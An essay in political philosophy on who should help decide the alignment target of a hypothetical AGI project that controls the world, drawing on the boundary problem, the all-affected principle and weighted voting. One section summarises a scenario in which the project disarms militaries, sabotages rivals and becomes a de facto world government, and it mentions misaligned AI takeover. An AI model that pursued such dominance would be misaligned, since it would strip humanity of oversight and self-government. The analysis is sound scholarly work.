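# The all-affected principle and the exclusion of outsiders from governing a controlling AGI project

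## What is the democratic boundary problem, and why would a single AGI project raise it?

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the demos, the group entitled to take part in a democratic decision. It usually comes up over borders, secession and the voting rights of migrants. A single project that controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do, would raise it for everyone alive. The builders of such a system have to choose its alignment target, the values or rules they train it to follow. Suppose a project board of twelve people votes on that target. Each member has one vote and the minority accepts the result, but about eight billion people then have to live with it.

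A controlling AGI project is a single company, state or coalition whose lead in AGI lets it decide the main questions for the rest of the world. No such project exists in late 2026, when several rival developers are at the frontier, so the whole argument is conditional on one emerging. The host nation is the state where the project operates and whose law applies to it. Outsiders are people with no formal part in the project's decisions, especially people outside the host nation.

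The complaint is about who voted, and it applies even though the board's procedure may be impeccable and its chosen target may be good. *Who Should Decide*, a work on the boundary problem, separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what the right answer is. Only the first is the boundary problem. One example is the choice of a charity for Marc's money. A well-informed friend might pick a better charity than Marc would, but it would still be strange to think that this entitled the friend to pick. Similarly, a board could choose an excellent target for the world without having legitimacy, the right to exercise power over people.

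### The regress

The standard definitions of democracy are little help here, because most of them take the voters as given. Gustaf Arrhenius discusses two classic examples in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018). The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined the democratic method as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide by competing for the people's vote. He had states in mind, but his definition doesn't specify who the people are, so a board of twelve with a contested election for its chair would qualify. The legal philosopher Alf Ross graded democracies partly by the share of an already constituted people who may vote. If the board counts as the people and all twelve members may vote, it gets the highest grade on that measure.

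The American political scientist Frederick Whelan named the boundary problem in 1983. When people disagree about who should vote on something, the natural democratic response is to vote on that too. But the second vote also needs an electorate, and if people disagree about who belongs in it, they need a third vote, and so on without end. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had described the difficulty in 1956: "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." Whelan concluded that democracy is a method for groups that already exist, and that it cannot determine who belongs to them. He hoped that admitting this would moderate the claims people make for democracy as the sole foundation of legitimate government.

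He also saw that the problem continues after a community is founded. However fair the voting inside the community, its results depend partly on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who is in it, words that the political theorist Robert Goodin quotes in Paul Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). For an AGI project, those earlier decisions would include which investors got board seats, whom the founders trusted, and which country had the data centres.

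Who is allowed to vote can decide the result, as a Swedish road charge shows. In 2006 Stockholm ran a seven-month trial of a charge on cars entering and leaving the inner city, and in September the city's residents voted on whether to keep it. Many people in the suburbs drove in regularly and would have to pay, and Arrhenius uses the case because so many Swedes thought these commuters should have had a vote too. The city voted yes by 53% to 47%, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* (2006), in the bulletin of the campaign group Transport & Environment. Fourteen of the 25 other municipalities in the area held their own referendums, in which only 39.8% voted yes. If all the ballots had been counted together, the charge would have lost, with 47.5% in favour.

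That total is biased towards no as a measure of regional opinion, because only about half of the neighbouring municipalities voted and, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a study of the scheme's first five years, opponents of the charges had pushed for those referendums. Deciding where to hold a poll raises the boundary problem again, and voters were not asked whose votes should count. The outgoing government had said that it would go by the city's result alone, while the main parties of the incoming government, according to Transport & Environment, did not recognise a majority for the charge. The new government kept the charge anyway and directed the revenue to roads.

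Arrhenius denies that the regress defeats democratic theory. He thinks Whelan begs the question by assuming that only a prior vote could settle who is entitled to vote. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that maximises well-being, but none of them uses that rule to find out what well-being is. Similarly, democrats can work out by argument who ought to be in the demos, then judge real electorates by how close they come. He also argues that if only a democratic decision could justify adopting a democratic principle, nobody could justifiably introduce democracy in a country that lacked it.

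This seems right as a point of logic. It helps less with the politics, because someone has to apply the theory, and in the AGI case the most readily available candidate is the project itself. Arrhenius concedes that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as having a stake in a decision. He thinks a vote on that question should intuitively include everyone, but he regards such a vote as impossible in practice and offers it only as an ideal to approximate. So the boundary problem may well have a correct answer, but the board cannot establish its own right to decide by voting that it has that right.

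He also treats democracy as one ideal among several, to be weighed against others such as welfare. Showing that twelve people are the wrong electorate would therefore count against letting them decide, but would not by itself rule it out.

### Constituency, domain and scope

David Miller, an Oxford political theorist, argues in Bowman's collection that adding voters is too narrow a remedy, and that the problem has three variables. The constituency is the people who take part in deciding, the domain is where and over whom the decisions apply, and the scope is the range of matters the body may decide. In Miller's example, Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection within the city but has no power over health services, and it is far from obvious that this limit on its scope makes Oxford less democratic.

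Ideally, constituency, domain and scope match, so that a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for an area that they and only they inhabit. When the three don't match, Miller argues, changing any of them can fix the problem. Stockholm could have changed the constituency by letting the suburbs vote, or the domain by exempting suburban drivers. Giving the question to another body would have changed the scope of what the city decides. This is roughly what happened under Swedish law. The charge counted as a tax, and municipalities may not create new taxes, so the national parliament had the final decision.

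A controlling AGI project would be about as badly misaligned, in Miller's sense, as a decision-making body can be. Its constituency is a board. Its domain is the world. Its scope is close to unlimited, because a decision about what a very powerful AI obeys has most other political decisions folded into it. The repairs are the same in kind:

- Outsiders could join the constituency, through seats, votes or representatives.
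- The project could shrink its domain, leaving other countries their own laws, armies and economies and using its AGI to govern nobody outside its membership.
- It could give up part of its scope, keeping charge of security and training schedules, say, while some wider body settled the alignment target or the use of force.

Each of these options has drawbacks. A larger constituency makes decisions more slowly and may include governments that abuse their own people. A smaller domain depends on the project keeping its promise not to expand it, and the more powerful the project is, the less anyone else can do if it breaks that promise. Scope is hard to divide into technical and political matters because the central technical choice is what the system should value.

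Another option is to leave boundaries where history put them. Miller describes this as the conservative response to the regress, which holds that if every way of drawing the demos is partly arbitrary, we should keep the existing nation-states. For a single AGI project, this would give the decision to the host nation by default. Miller finds this response unsatisfactory because people have redrawn boundaries before in ways that made democracy work better. He is just as wary of treating every boundary as permanently open to challenge, since a demos needs some stability to make coherent decisions over time. He also allows that rules can be legitimate without a common electorate, for instance when states negotiate them with one another.

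### How a first AGI project could become a world government

Firms sell important products everywhere without governing anyone, so it is not obvious that a company or agency with a very good AI would have the whole world as its domain. *AGI and World Government*, a research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that AGI could be different. It was published in January 2026 by Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for AGI.

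They begin by assuming that alignment is achievable, so that an AI system follows the target its builders give it. Somebody then has to write that target in a document, which developers call a constitution or a model specification. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on how to interpret unclear parts of the document and whether to change it. By default, then, the board controls how the AGI and the project's later systems behave.

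The next step is an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI. If it is large enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and at first only the project has it. MacAskill and Hadshar think this could give the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects big enough for complete world domination. (The footnotes in the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* credit the term to Bostrom's 2014 work.) In their examples, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm every other military without bloodshed, stop rivals from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force, and take control of resources in space. They say that this is speculative.

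If it happened, the project would at some point determine what came next for the world. It might hand power back by publishing its models or by giving the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to political leaders, but that would still be the project's choice. The project would be a world government in practice, even if no one proclaimed it one, and its board's vote on the alignment target would be something like a constitutional vote for humanity in which only twelve people could take part.

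According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the likelihood of such an advantage depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long the fast progress lasts, and how far the project can manage without third parties. A short burst of progress might leave rivals close enough to catch up. If a longer one relied on foreign chip-making equipment, the suppliers would have bargaining power. MacAskill and Hadshar call an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they say only that the evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. Even such an explosion would produce the advantage only if other actors did not check the project in time.

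Who runs the project also affects how likely it is to end up governing the world. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control once it sees what is happening. A government has no such power above it, though other countries might threaten war or withhold components for semiconductor manufacturing until it shares the model weights. A coalition of countries would be harder to pressure this way, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

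The company case therefore tends to turn into the government case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the final stage of that process, in which a government has brought all AGI development into one project under its direct control. It cites the US Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. Together, these powers might effectively ban training frontier systems anywhere else in the country.

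MacAskill and Hadshar describe Forethought's note as work in progress on a line of research they do not plan to continue, and its recommendations as weakly held. They list other possible outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up, misaligned AI takes over, or the world coordinates sensibly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy disputes the starting point and expects even aligned systems to take over, since an AI that enforced human rule forever would itself be the ruler. On that view the boundary problem no longer applies, because no board would be in charge either.

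These are real doubts, and because the argument requires every step to be right, we should be less confident in it than in any one step. But the boundary problem doesn't depend on all of the steps, since world government is just the most extreme case. A project that could only keep rivals from building AGI, and set the terms on which other countries used its own, would already be deciding a great deal for people who had no part in it.

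### Two kinds of exclusion

Outsiders differ in how much influence they have over the project. If the host nation is a democracy, its citizens who do not belong to the project have at least indirect influence. They elect the government whose laws the project must obey and, if the government runs the project, the people who appoint its board. If they are shut out, they can turn to legislation, hearings, courts and the next election. It is unclear how long these remedies would keep working. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that the chief executive of a private project could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them once the company had AGI. This is partly why they prefer a government-led project, though they grant in a footnote in the LessWrong copy that government control might concentrate power even more, since governments face fewer checks than companies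 do.

People abroad lack even the indirect hold that the host nation's citizens have. They would be roughly 96% of the world's population if the host were the United States, and roughly 83% if it were China. Their governments can bargain, trade and threaten, but weak states mostly lack this leverage, and even strong states don't get a share in the decision from it. Even if an American project answered fully to Congress and the voters, Nigerians and Indonesians would still have no say in it. It might even serve them worse than a less accountable project would, if American voters wanted the benefits kept at home.

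Whether either exclusion is a democratic wrong depends on who belongs to the demos, and Bowman names two tests for this that dominate the literature. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision relevantly affects should have a say in it, while the all-subjected principle holds that everyone the decision binds or coerces should. Citizens of the host nation have a claim under both, since the project would shape their lives and their own state would enforce any law that came with it. People abroad would have a claim under the all-affected principle if anything close to Forethought's scenario came about. Their claim under the all-subjected principle depends on whether power that reaches them from another country's project binds them or only affects them.

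## Does the all-affected principle give everyone on Earth a say?

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle to a maxim in the sixth-century Code of the emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Many scholars credit the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and that it underlay slogans like "No taxation without representation".

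Dahl also noticed that the all-affected principle could have odd implications. People in one city might have different stakes in its schools and its zoning rules, so perhaps each question should have its own electorate. People who pay more tax might deserve more votes. A friend of his in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because American politics affected his country so much. Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this. Fung and Gray find the suggestion absurd in one way, because the same reasoning would add billions of people to the American electorate, but hard to dismiss in another, because American policy has harmed many people abroad.

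A controlling AGI project would make the friend's suggestion harder to dismiss. American presidents affect Latin America a great deal, but governments there can respond to some extent. In Forethought's scenario, the project could disarm those governments.

Fung and Gray's own example, from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, is closer to this. A billionaire in Texas cools the planet by shooting sulphur into the atmosphere, which gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. They ask us to suppose that the United States is well governed, expects to gain, and fully supports him. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should still have a say. In the novel, people in the harmed regions have no vote, so their governments send spies, and one sends soldiers.

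### Who is affected, before anyone has decided?

Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that the all-affected principle cannot be applied simply by finding the people a decision affects and letting them vote. Lagerspetz sets out this argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) and then disputes its conclusion.

Suppose an AGI project can use its spare computing power either to design a malaria vaccine or to forecast earthquakes. The vaccine would change the lives of many Nigerians and hardly any Japanese, and the forecasts would do the reverse. If only people whose situation the decision actually changes get a vote, nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. The list would also be wrong, because if the project chose the vaccine, it would leave out nearly all Japanese, who surely had an interest in a decision that went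 against them. The natural fix is to include everyone who would be affected under either option.

But besides those two options, the same computing power could go to thousands of other uses, each of which would help somebody. Those people lose out when their option isn't on the ballot. Lagerspetz makes the same point about a dollar or an hour of someone's time, which could always have gone to something else. So practically everyone could be affected. Goodin accepted this and concluded that an ideal democracy would offer "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was not practical and asked which feasible arrangements would come closest to it.

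Arrhenius thinks the last step is a mistake. On his account, people are affected if they have something at stake in the choice between the options actually on offer. In a case he takes from David Miller, group X gains 10 units and group Y loses 10 under one policy, while under another X gains 5 and Y neither gains nor loses. Y could lose 10 units depending on the choice, so Y belongs in the electorate whichever policy wins. This removes the circularity without including people who would have had a stake in some other choice. Where effects are uncertain, people have less influence the less likely the effects are, and Arrhenius expects most people to have little or no influence over most decisions.

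Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a version between the two, in which the demos includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. He wrote this for states. For an AGI project, capacity would be the important condition, because the demos would grow as the project became able to do more.

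All three versions of the principle include everyone in the choice of alignment target, so it hardly matters here which version is right. Whether the system is trained to obey the host government or to weigh everyone's interests will affect every person alive, and this is foreseeable even if the details aren't.

Under Arrhenius's version, a board that chooses the options could shrink its electorate by offering fewer of them. Suppose it votes on two targets that ignore foreigners equally. Foreigners then have no stake in which one wins, so they get no vote, even though a third target that nobody proposed would have served them well. Goodin's version avoids this problem because it also gives people a vote on proposals for proposals. Arrhenius could probably avoid it too, since he counts control of the agenda as a kind of influence, but he would need to treat the choice of options as a separate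 decision with its own affected people.

### The objection that too many people would vote

Lagerspetz has two complaints about Goodin's conclusion. One is that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. Since not everyone can vote on everything, we still need some other principle to determine who votes on what.

The other complaint is that extra voters can do harm. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people, and a million unaffected people vote on it too. People with nothing at stake could then outvote the thousand. Goodin answers that people with no interest in a question will vote at random, so their votes will cancel out and the thousand will decide. Lagerspetz replies that real voters act on trivial interests, old prejudices and dislike of how other people live. He adds that if extra voters never mattered, a small nation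 could not complain about being annexed by a large one as long as its people kept their votes.

Goodin's answer faces a problem even if the unaffected vote at random. A million random votes rarely split evenly. The gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, which is as large as the whole affected group. So a unanimous thousand would win about 84% of the time, and if they split 600 to 400, their majority would win only about 58% of the time. If the unaffected million voted against them by just 50.1% to 49.9%, that margin would be 2,000 votes, twice as many as the affected group could cast.

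Both complaints are much weaker when a decision affects everyone, because no unaffected people can outnumber the affected and there is no boundary to draw. Few decisions affect everyone. Lagerspetz says that even the most ardent cosmopolitans would give a world government only a handful of global issues, but the choice of what a world-controlling AI obeys would surely be one of them.

Having eight billion people vote is still impractical, but Lagerspetz denies that this makes the host nation's voters the next best choice, or even a better one than a board of twelve. Whatever makes it impractical or wrong to put a question to all of humanity may also count against putting it to one nation. And if there are several ways of being close to the ideal, arrangement C can be closer than D in one way, D closer than E in another, and E closer than C in a third, so there may be no overall ranking. A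 national electorate is far larger than an AGI project's board, but its members may share an interest in keeping the gains at home. A few hundred people drawn by lot from the whole world would be a much smaller group than that electorate, but arguably a closer match to humanity.

Arrhenius thinks we can still recognise clear cases of better and worse, just as we can tell who is tall without measuring exactly. That seems right for extreme cases, but it is less clear that the choice between the board and the host nation is one of them.

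Goodin has been less worried about feasibility than his critics. In *Global democracy* (2010), he grants that people dismiss a popularly elected chamber of the United Nations as wildly unrealistic, but points out that countries, too, greatly extended the vote only very late in their democratisation.

Goodin (2024) also offers a more usable version of his view in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*. Electorates have usually been territorial, he argues, because people who lived near one another used to interact most often, most deeply, across the widest range of matters and with the most certainty. Nearness was therefore a stand-in for affected interests. It worked well for a place like Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, if we imagine that nothing Japan did affected anyone outside it. It works badly now, so the reasons that once supported giving our neighbours a vote also support giving one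 to some people far away. If only some kinds of law affect them, they might vote on only those, as happens in federal systems. This suits an AGI project better than having everyone vote on everything.

### Which of the project's decisions reach everyone

A community can owe outsiders a say on one matter but not on another. Arrhenius gives the example of Waco, Texas. The school curriculum there doesn't concern Icelanders, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use might, if it destroys the ozone layer.

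Three of the project's decisions would affect everyone on Earth. The alignment target would determine how the system treated everyone who dealt with it or lived under its influence. Releasing the model weights would spread the benefits and the opportunities for misuse to every country, and nobody could recall the copies. Military use would affect even people it never targeted, because their governments would have to plan around a power they could not resist.

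Hiring an accountant or leasing an office affects the staff, the applicants, the landlord and perhaps the neighbours. Goodin's 2007 reading gives everyone a say even in the lease, because the rent could have paid for mosquito nets for people in other countries. That is a good reason to prefer a narrower reading for ordinary decisions.

Some decisions fall in between. The site of a data centre mostly matters to the people who share its electricity and water, unless moving it would put the project under a different government. Hiring matters to outsiders if the new employee will lead the team that writes the alignment target. Arrhenius's adjustment for probability would give outsiders a little influence over such choices, though working out how much would be tedious. It would be simpler to give them a real say over the target and let the project hire whoever it needed to implement that target.

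The project might reply that it is entitled to make its own choices however much other people care about them. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument about a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her decision matters enormously to all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Arrhenius agrees that they shouldn't vote, but denies that the case refutes the all-affected principle. He argues that her interest in choosing whom to marry is so vital that she should have a veto, and that the suitors can still plead with her or send flowers. Having a say doesn't always mean having a vote, so it takes a separate argument to show when outsiders are owed a vote and not just fair consideration. But it is hard to see what comparable interest a board of twelve would have in choosing the rules for how an AI treats everybody else.

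### Votes weighted by stake

The Roman maxim was about what touches all *similarly*. When a decision touches people very unequally, equal votes let those who barely care outvote those who care a great deal. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey therefore reject equality as the basic rule. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), they propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". Equal votes are then the right rule for the special case where stakes are roughly equal, as they often are in national elections. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think their principle "cries out" for some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

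Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, calculate each person's share of the votes on a decision by dividing their stake in it by the total of everyone's stakes. The shares are recalculated for each decision. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted by stake, so each person gets what matters most to them.

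If an AGI project's host nation has 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, in a world of 8.2 billion, there are 7.86 billion outsiders. If votes are proportional to stakes and each host citizen has *k* times as much at stake as each outsider, the host nation's share of the votes is 340*k* / (340*k* + 7,860).

| Host citizen's stake compared with an outsider's | Host nation's share of votes |
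|---|---|
| Equal | 4.1% |
| 2 times as large | 8.0% |
| 5 times as large | 17.8% |
| 10 times as large | 30.2% |
| 23.1 times as large | 50.0% |

So the host nation gets a majority only if each citizen has more than about 23 times as much at stake as each outsider. A host with 1.4 billion people, like China, would need a ratio of just under five. For a board of twelve to decide alone for the whole world, each member would need a stake nearly 700 million times the average.

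Citizens of the host nation might well have more at stake than outsiders in some of these decisions. They would live under the project's national government, pay for some of the project, and be near its facilities if an enemy attacked them. But it is hard to see how these differences could give them 23 times as much at stake in a question like the alignment target.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support weighting votes with a short theorem. *I*(*x*) measures how well a person does under option *x*, and *f* is a function that rises more slowly as people become better off, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|. If everyone votes for whatever is better for them, *x* wins exactly when the people who gain from it have more total weight than the people who lose, which is the same as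 the total of *f*(*I*) being higher under *x*. Weighted voting therefore ranks the options by this total, so it can't produce the cycles that ordinary majority voting sometimes does, where *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*.

The choice of *f* can matter a lot. Suppose that under one alignment target, most of the gains stay in the host nation, and each host citizen ends up at 121 on some scale of well-being and each outsider at 16. Under another target, the gains are shared, and they end up at 100 and 25. Each host citizen has 21 points at stake and each outsider 9, which gives the host nation about 9% of the votes. If *f* is instead the square root, the host citizen's stake is 11 − 10 = 1 and the outsider's is 5 − 4 = 1, so the host nation is back at about 4%.

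Angell and Huseby object that this builds a theory of distributive justice into the voting rule before anyone has voted on it. The objection seems especially strong for an alignment target, because the target might determine how an AGI shares things out, and whoever chose *f* would then have already decided part of what people were voting on. Angell and Huseby also doubt that the method would reliably promote justice, because people who get extra votes for being badly off might use them to support unjust policies.

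Goodin and Tanasoca propose a different scheme, which gives each person the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby read the scheme as also taking account of how powerful each polity is, so a person who already votes in France would get less weight in an Australian decision than a person who already votes in Sweden. They call this reading somewhat speculative and think the result is unfair. If the reading is correct, citizens of a powerful host nation would have less weight in the project's decisions than most outsiders, because they already have votes in a powerful state.

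Lagerspetz distrusts weighting votes because of its history. Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes according to the taxes they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors, so a rich minority could dominate. Defenders of these systems argued that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz thinks this argument was self-serving but consistent with a principle based on interests. He also argues that weighting requires prior agreement on what the issues are, whose interests they affect and how strongly, and how to balance those interests, all of which people argue about in politics. According to *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, some egalitarians go further and hold that people can't relate to one another as equals in a democracy without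 one person, one vote.

These are good reasons to be wary of weighting, but they don't help the host nation much, because its share of an unweighted worldwide electorate is 4%.

### Would a shared risk of death make stakes equal?

Money would be the easiest measure of people's stakes, but probably the worst. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure human flourishing instead, and Angell and Huseby point out that a poor community at risk of losing its traditional way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. Arrhenius thinks we need an index based on our judgements about which effects entitle people to a say. This index would leave out some effects that people feel strongly, such as disgust at what their neighbours read.

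Stakes also depend on which two options we compare. If the choice is between a system that obeys the host's elected government and one that obeys the project's chief executive, host citizens may have much more to lose than outsiders. If the choice is between a system that serves only the host nation and one that serves everybody, outsiders may have more to lose. So *k* has no single value for the alignment target, and in some comparisons the host nation's fair share would be below 4%.

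The risk of extinction might be enough to give everyone on Earth a say. If an AGI could kill everyone, everyone has a life at stake, and a life in Jakarta is worth as much as a life in San Francisco. A twenty-year-old has more years to lose than an eighty-year-old, but differences like that exist within every country and don't obviously favour the country hosting the project.

If a person's stake is the difference in value between the options, as Arrhenius suggests, an outsider may have no say over a gamble with her own life. Suppose the project can release its system this year or wait a year, and the rest of each person's life is worth 100 units. Early release is worth 3 units to each host citizen and 1 unit to each outsider, but it adds some risk of killing everyone. If the added risk is one percentage point, each person has an expected loss of 1 unit. The host citizen then gains 2 units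 overall, while the outsider breaks even and so has no stake and no say. If the added risk is ten points, the host citizen loses 7 units and the outsider loses 9, and the host nation gets about 3% of the votes.

The result for the smaller risk seems clearly wrong. A person whose life somebody else is gambling with has a claim to be asked, even if the bet is fair to her on average. One way to avoid this result is to add together the sizes of each person's gains and losses instead of offsetting one against the other. Angell and Huseby's account lends some support to this, since it bases a person's stake on how many of her interests a decision affects, how important they are to her and how far it affects them. For the smaller risk, the stakes are then 4 for each person in the host nation and 2 for each outsider, which gives the host nation 8% of the votes. For the larger risk they are 13 and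 11, which gives it about 5%.

A shared risk of death therefore makes people's stakes nearly equal only if it is large compared with everything else the decision changes. If the risk is small, the unequal benefits still make up much of each person's stake.

### Those who cannot vote

An alignment target chosen this decade could affect people for centuries, along with animals and perhaps AI systems. The numbers above don't include future people, animals or AI systems.

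Future people are the largest group. At roughly 130 million births a year, the people born over the next 63 years or so will outnumber everyone alive today. They can't vote now, and theorists disagree about whether the all-affected principle covers them. Torbjörn Tännsjö, as Arrhenius quotes him, states the principle as a right to take part in the decision, which future people cannot do. Lagerspetz thinks the principle therefore leaves them out, and that Ludvig Beckman was mistaken to treat future generations as one aspect of it. We can appoint someone to speak for the unborn, but the unborn can't authorise or dismiss that person, so Lagerspetz regards such representation as a way of improving decisions and not as a form of participation. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) argues more generally that democratic procedures are about the agency of the people, so only agents can have the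 vote, and some beings have interests without being agents.

The problem looks harder to avoid under Hultin Rosenberg's version, which is based on the foreseeable consequences of decisions within a body's power. A project that could fix the values of the dominant AI for centuries would foreseeably affect people who don't exist yet. His wording doesn't obviously exclude them, though it leaves open how they could take part.

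Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a way to include them. They think their principle rests on a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so, and a trustee should hold the share of power of anyone who can't. Those who need a trustee include young children and people with the most serious cognitive disabilities, and they suggest that animals could be included too.

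If each future person counted as much as a living one, trustees for future people could outvote everyone alive, and whoever appointed the trustees would control the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by having the whole electorate represent future generations. But that leaves each voter with the same share as before, so the unborn gain only as much as living voters choose to give them. A project that wanted to exclude living outsiders could also misuse the idea of trustees by appointing itself trustee for future people and claiming most of the votes.

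The main difficulty with animals is that we don't know how to compare their stakes with ours. They clearly have interests, and a very capable AI might greatly help or harm them, for instance by running farms or clearing land. They will never be able to correct a trustee who gets those interests wrong.

Unlike animals, AI systems might be able to take part in decisions without having a stake in them. An AGI could presumably argue, plan and cast a ballot, so it might look more like an agent than an animal does. But whether anything can go well or badly for it is an open question, and if nothing can, it has no stake for the all-affected principle to protect. If it does have interests, the alignment target may determine what they are. The finished system's approval of its target would then prove very little, since its builders could have trained it to approve. Giving each system a vote would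 be even worse, because a project that could copy its AGI a billion times could add a billion voters.

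## Are outsiders owed a vote, or only fair consideration of their interests?

A controlling AGI project could admit that its decisions affect everyone on Earth and still deny that it owes everyone a vote. It could say that it owes outsiders fair treatment, which it can give them without letting them decide anything. Miller makes the general argument in Bowman's collection. He thinks people whose interests are significantly affected by a decision can demand that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration, but usually can't demand to take part. He quotes the political theorist López-Guerra, who holds that a claim to just treatment by a group is "quite different from being entitled to participate" in its decisions. He also cites Ben Saunders and David Owen for the point that there are usually other ways to make sure people's interests are properly considered. But Owen's *Constituting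 the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends a version of the all-affected principle that covers the people a decision actually affects, and rejects Nozick's dismissal of the principle.

Miller has two main examples. People who apply for a job may care a lot about who gets it, and the selection committee should consider each of them impartially, but nobody thinks the applicants should sit on the committee. Similarly, employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake, but they should have no part in awarding the contract. One could reply that applicants influence the committee by sending in their credentials, but Miller answers that this stretches the word "influence" until it no longer means taking part in the decision.

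In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz gives the example of the 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016, who outnumbered its students and faculty combined. If they had all had a vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have had to admit them.

These cases show that a large stake isn't enough to earn someone a place among the decision-makers, and that including the people affected can spoil a decision that ought to be impartial. They don't show that a stake is never enough. Miller himself thinks he should be able to take part when his residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, although the association doesn't force anyone to do anything.

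The job case also differs from the AGI case because universities hire for a purpose separate from the candidates' interests, which is to get good teaching and research. *Who Should Decide* says that selectors should treat candidates professionally and fairly, but that giving their interests any further weight would be contrary to the purpose of hiring. It is hard to think of a similar purpose for the alignment target of a system that controls the world, apart from the lives of the people who will live under it. Outsiders could still be selfish or mistaken about the target, but the decision is mostly about their interests.

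### Two reasons for giving people a say

One instrumental reason to give people a vote is that the result is then more likely to serve their interests. Miller thinks this argument is missing a step, because a newly included group may be a minority and lose the vote. In the worst case, the old majority hardens its position when the newcomers challenge it. We can't know whether inclusion will help until we know how the body makes decisions.

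Suppose the project's board of twelve decides by simple majority and adds three seats for outsiders, who vote as a bloc. If each of the original twelve is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the outsiders determine the result about 61% of the time. But if each of the twelve has an 80% chance of supporting a plan the outsiders oppose, the plan passes about 93% of the time, compared with 98% without the new seats. Real board members with the same employer and nationality would tend to vote together, which could make the extra seats matter even less.

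Miller thinks people who lose one vote can expect to win others if the same body makes many decisions and the same majority doesn't always win. This offers less reassurance to people who lose a vote on an alignment target, which the project might set only once.

Stilz worries about large majorities as well. In her example, wind carries pollution from factories in Peru to Bolivia. If the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. Bolivians might do better with an international regulator that heard their representatives and let them appeal its rulings, even if they had no vote. She thinks voting protects people's interests only if voters know and care about one another's interests, and she doubts that the world's people do today.

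Unlike the Bolivians, outsiders to an AGI project would be the overwhelming majority in a worldwide vote. Those at risk of being outvoted there would be small peoples, and perhaps the host nation's own citizens. Miller's worry applies instead to a few outsiders on a board.

The other argument for giving people a say is that a group may impose a decision on them only through a procedure in which they can take part, whatever the results. People who lose the vote still had a chance to make their case, so Miller's point about minorities isn't an objection to this argument. He doubts, though, that having interests at stake is enough to require such a procedure. Stilz describes a benevolent monarch who considers his subjects' interests, gives them advocates and lets them plead their case, but shares none of his power. She concludes that consideration isn't enough to make a decision democratic.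 Miller could agree, since he denies only that outsiders are always owed a democratic decision.

AGI might weaken the instrumental case for a vote. A very capable system could perhaps interview billions of people and predict what would be good for them better than an election could. Voters would still have some leverage that people who had only been interviewed would lack. Better predictions also would not answer someone who thinks she is entitled to help decide how she is ruled.

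### A promise to weigh everyone's interests

Suppose the project trains its system to give equal weight to every person's interests, and promises never to change this. If the project owes outsiders only due consideration, it seems to have met its obligation.

A large charitable foundation is in a somewhat similar position, since it tries to serve people who have no control over it. *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, by Saunders-Hastings and Reich, discusses an HIV/AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but pregnancy-related deaths and child mortality had risen. Critics suspected that higher salaries in AIDS care had drawn doctors away from primary care. The director of the Global Fund, a partner of the foundation, admitted there might have been a "distorting effect", but said the Global Fund wasn't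 a fund for local health.

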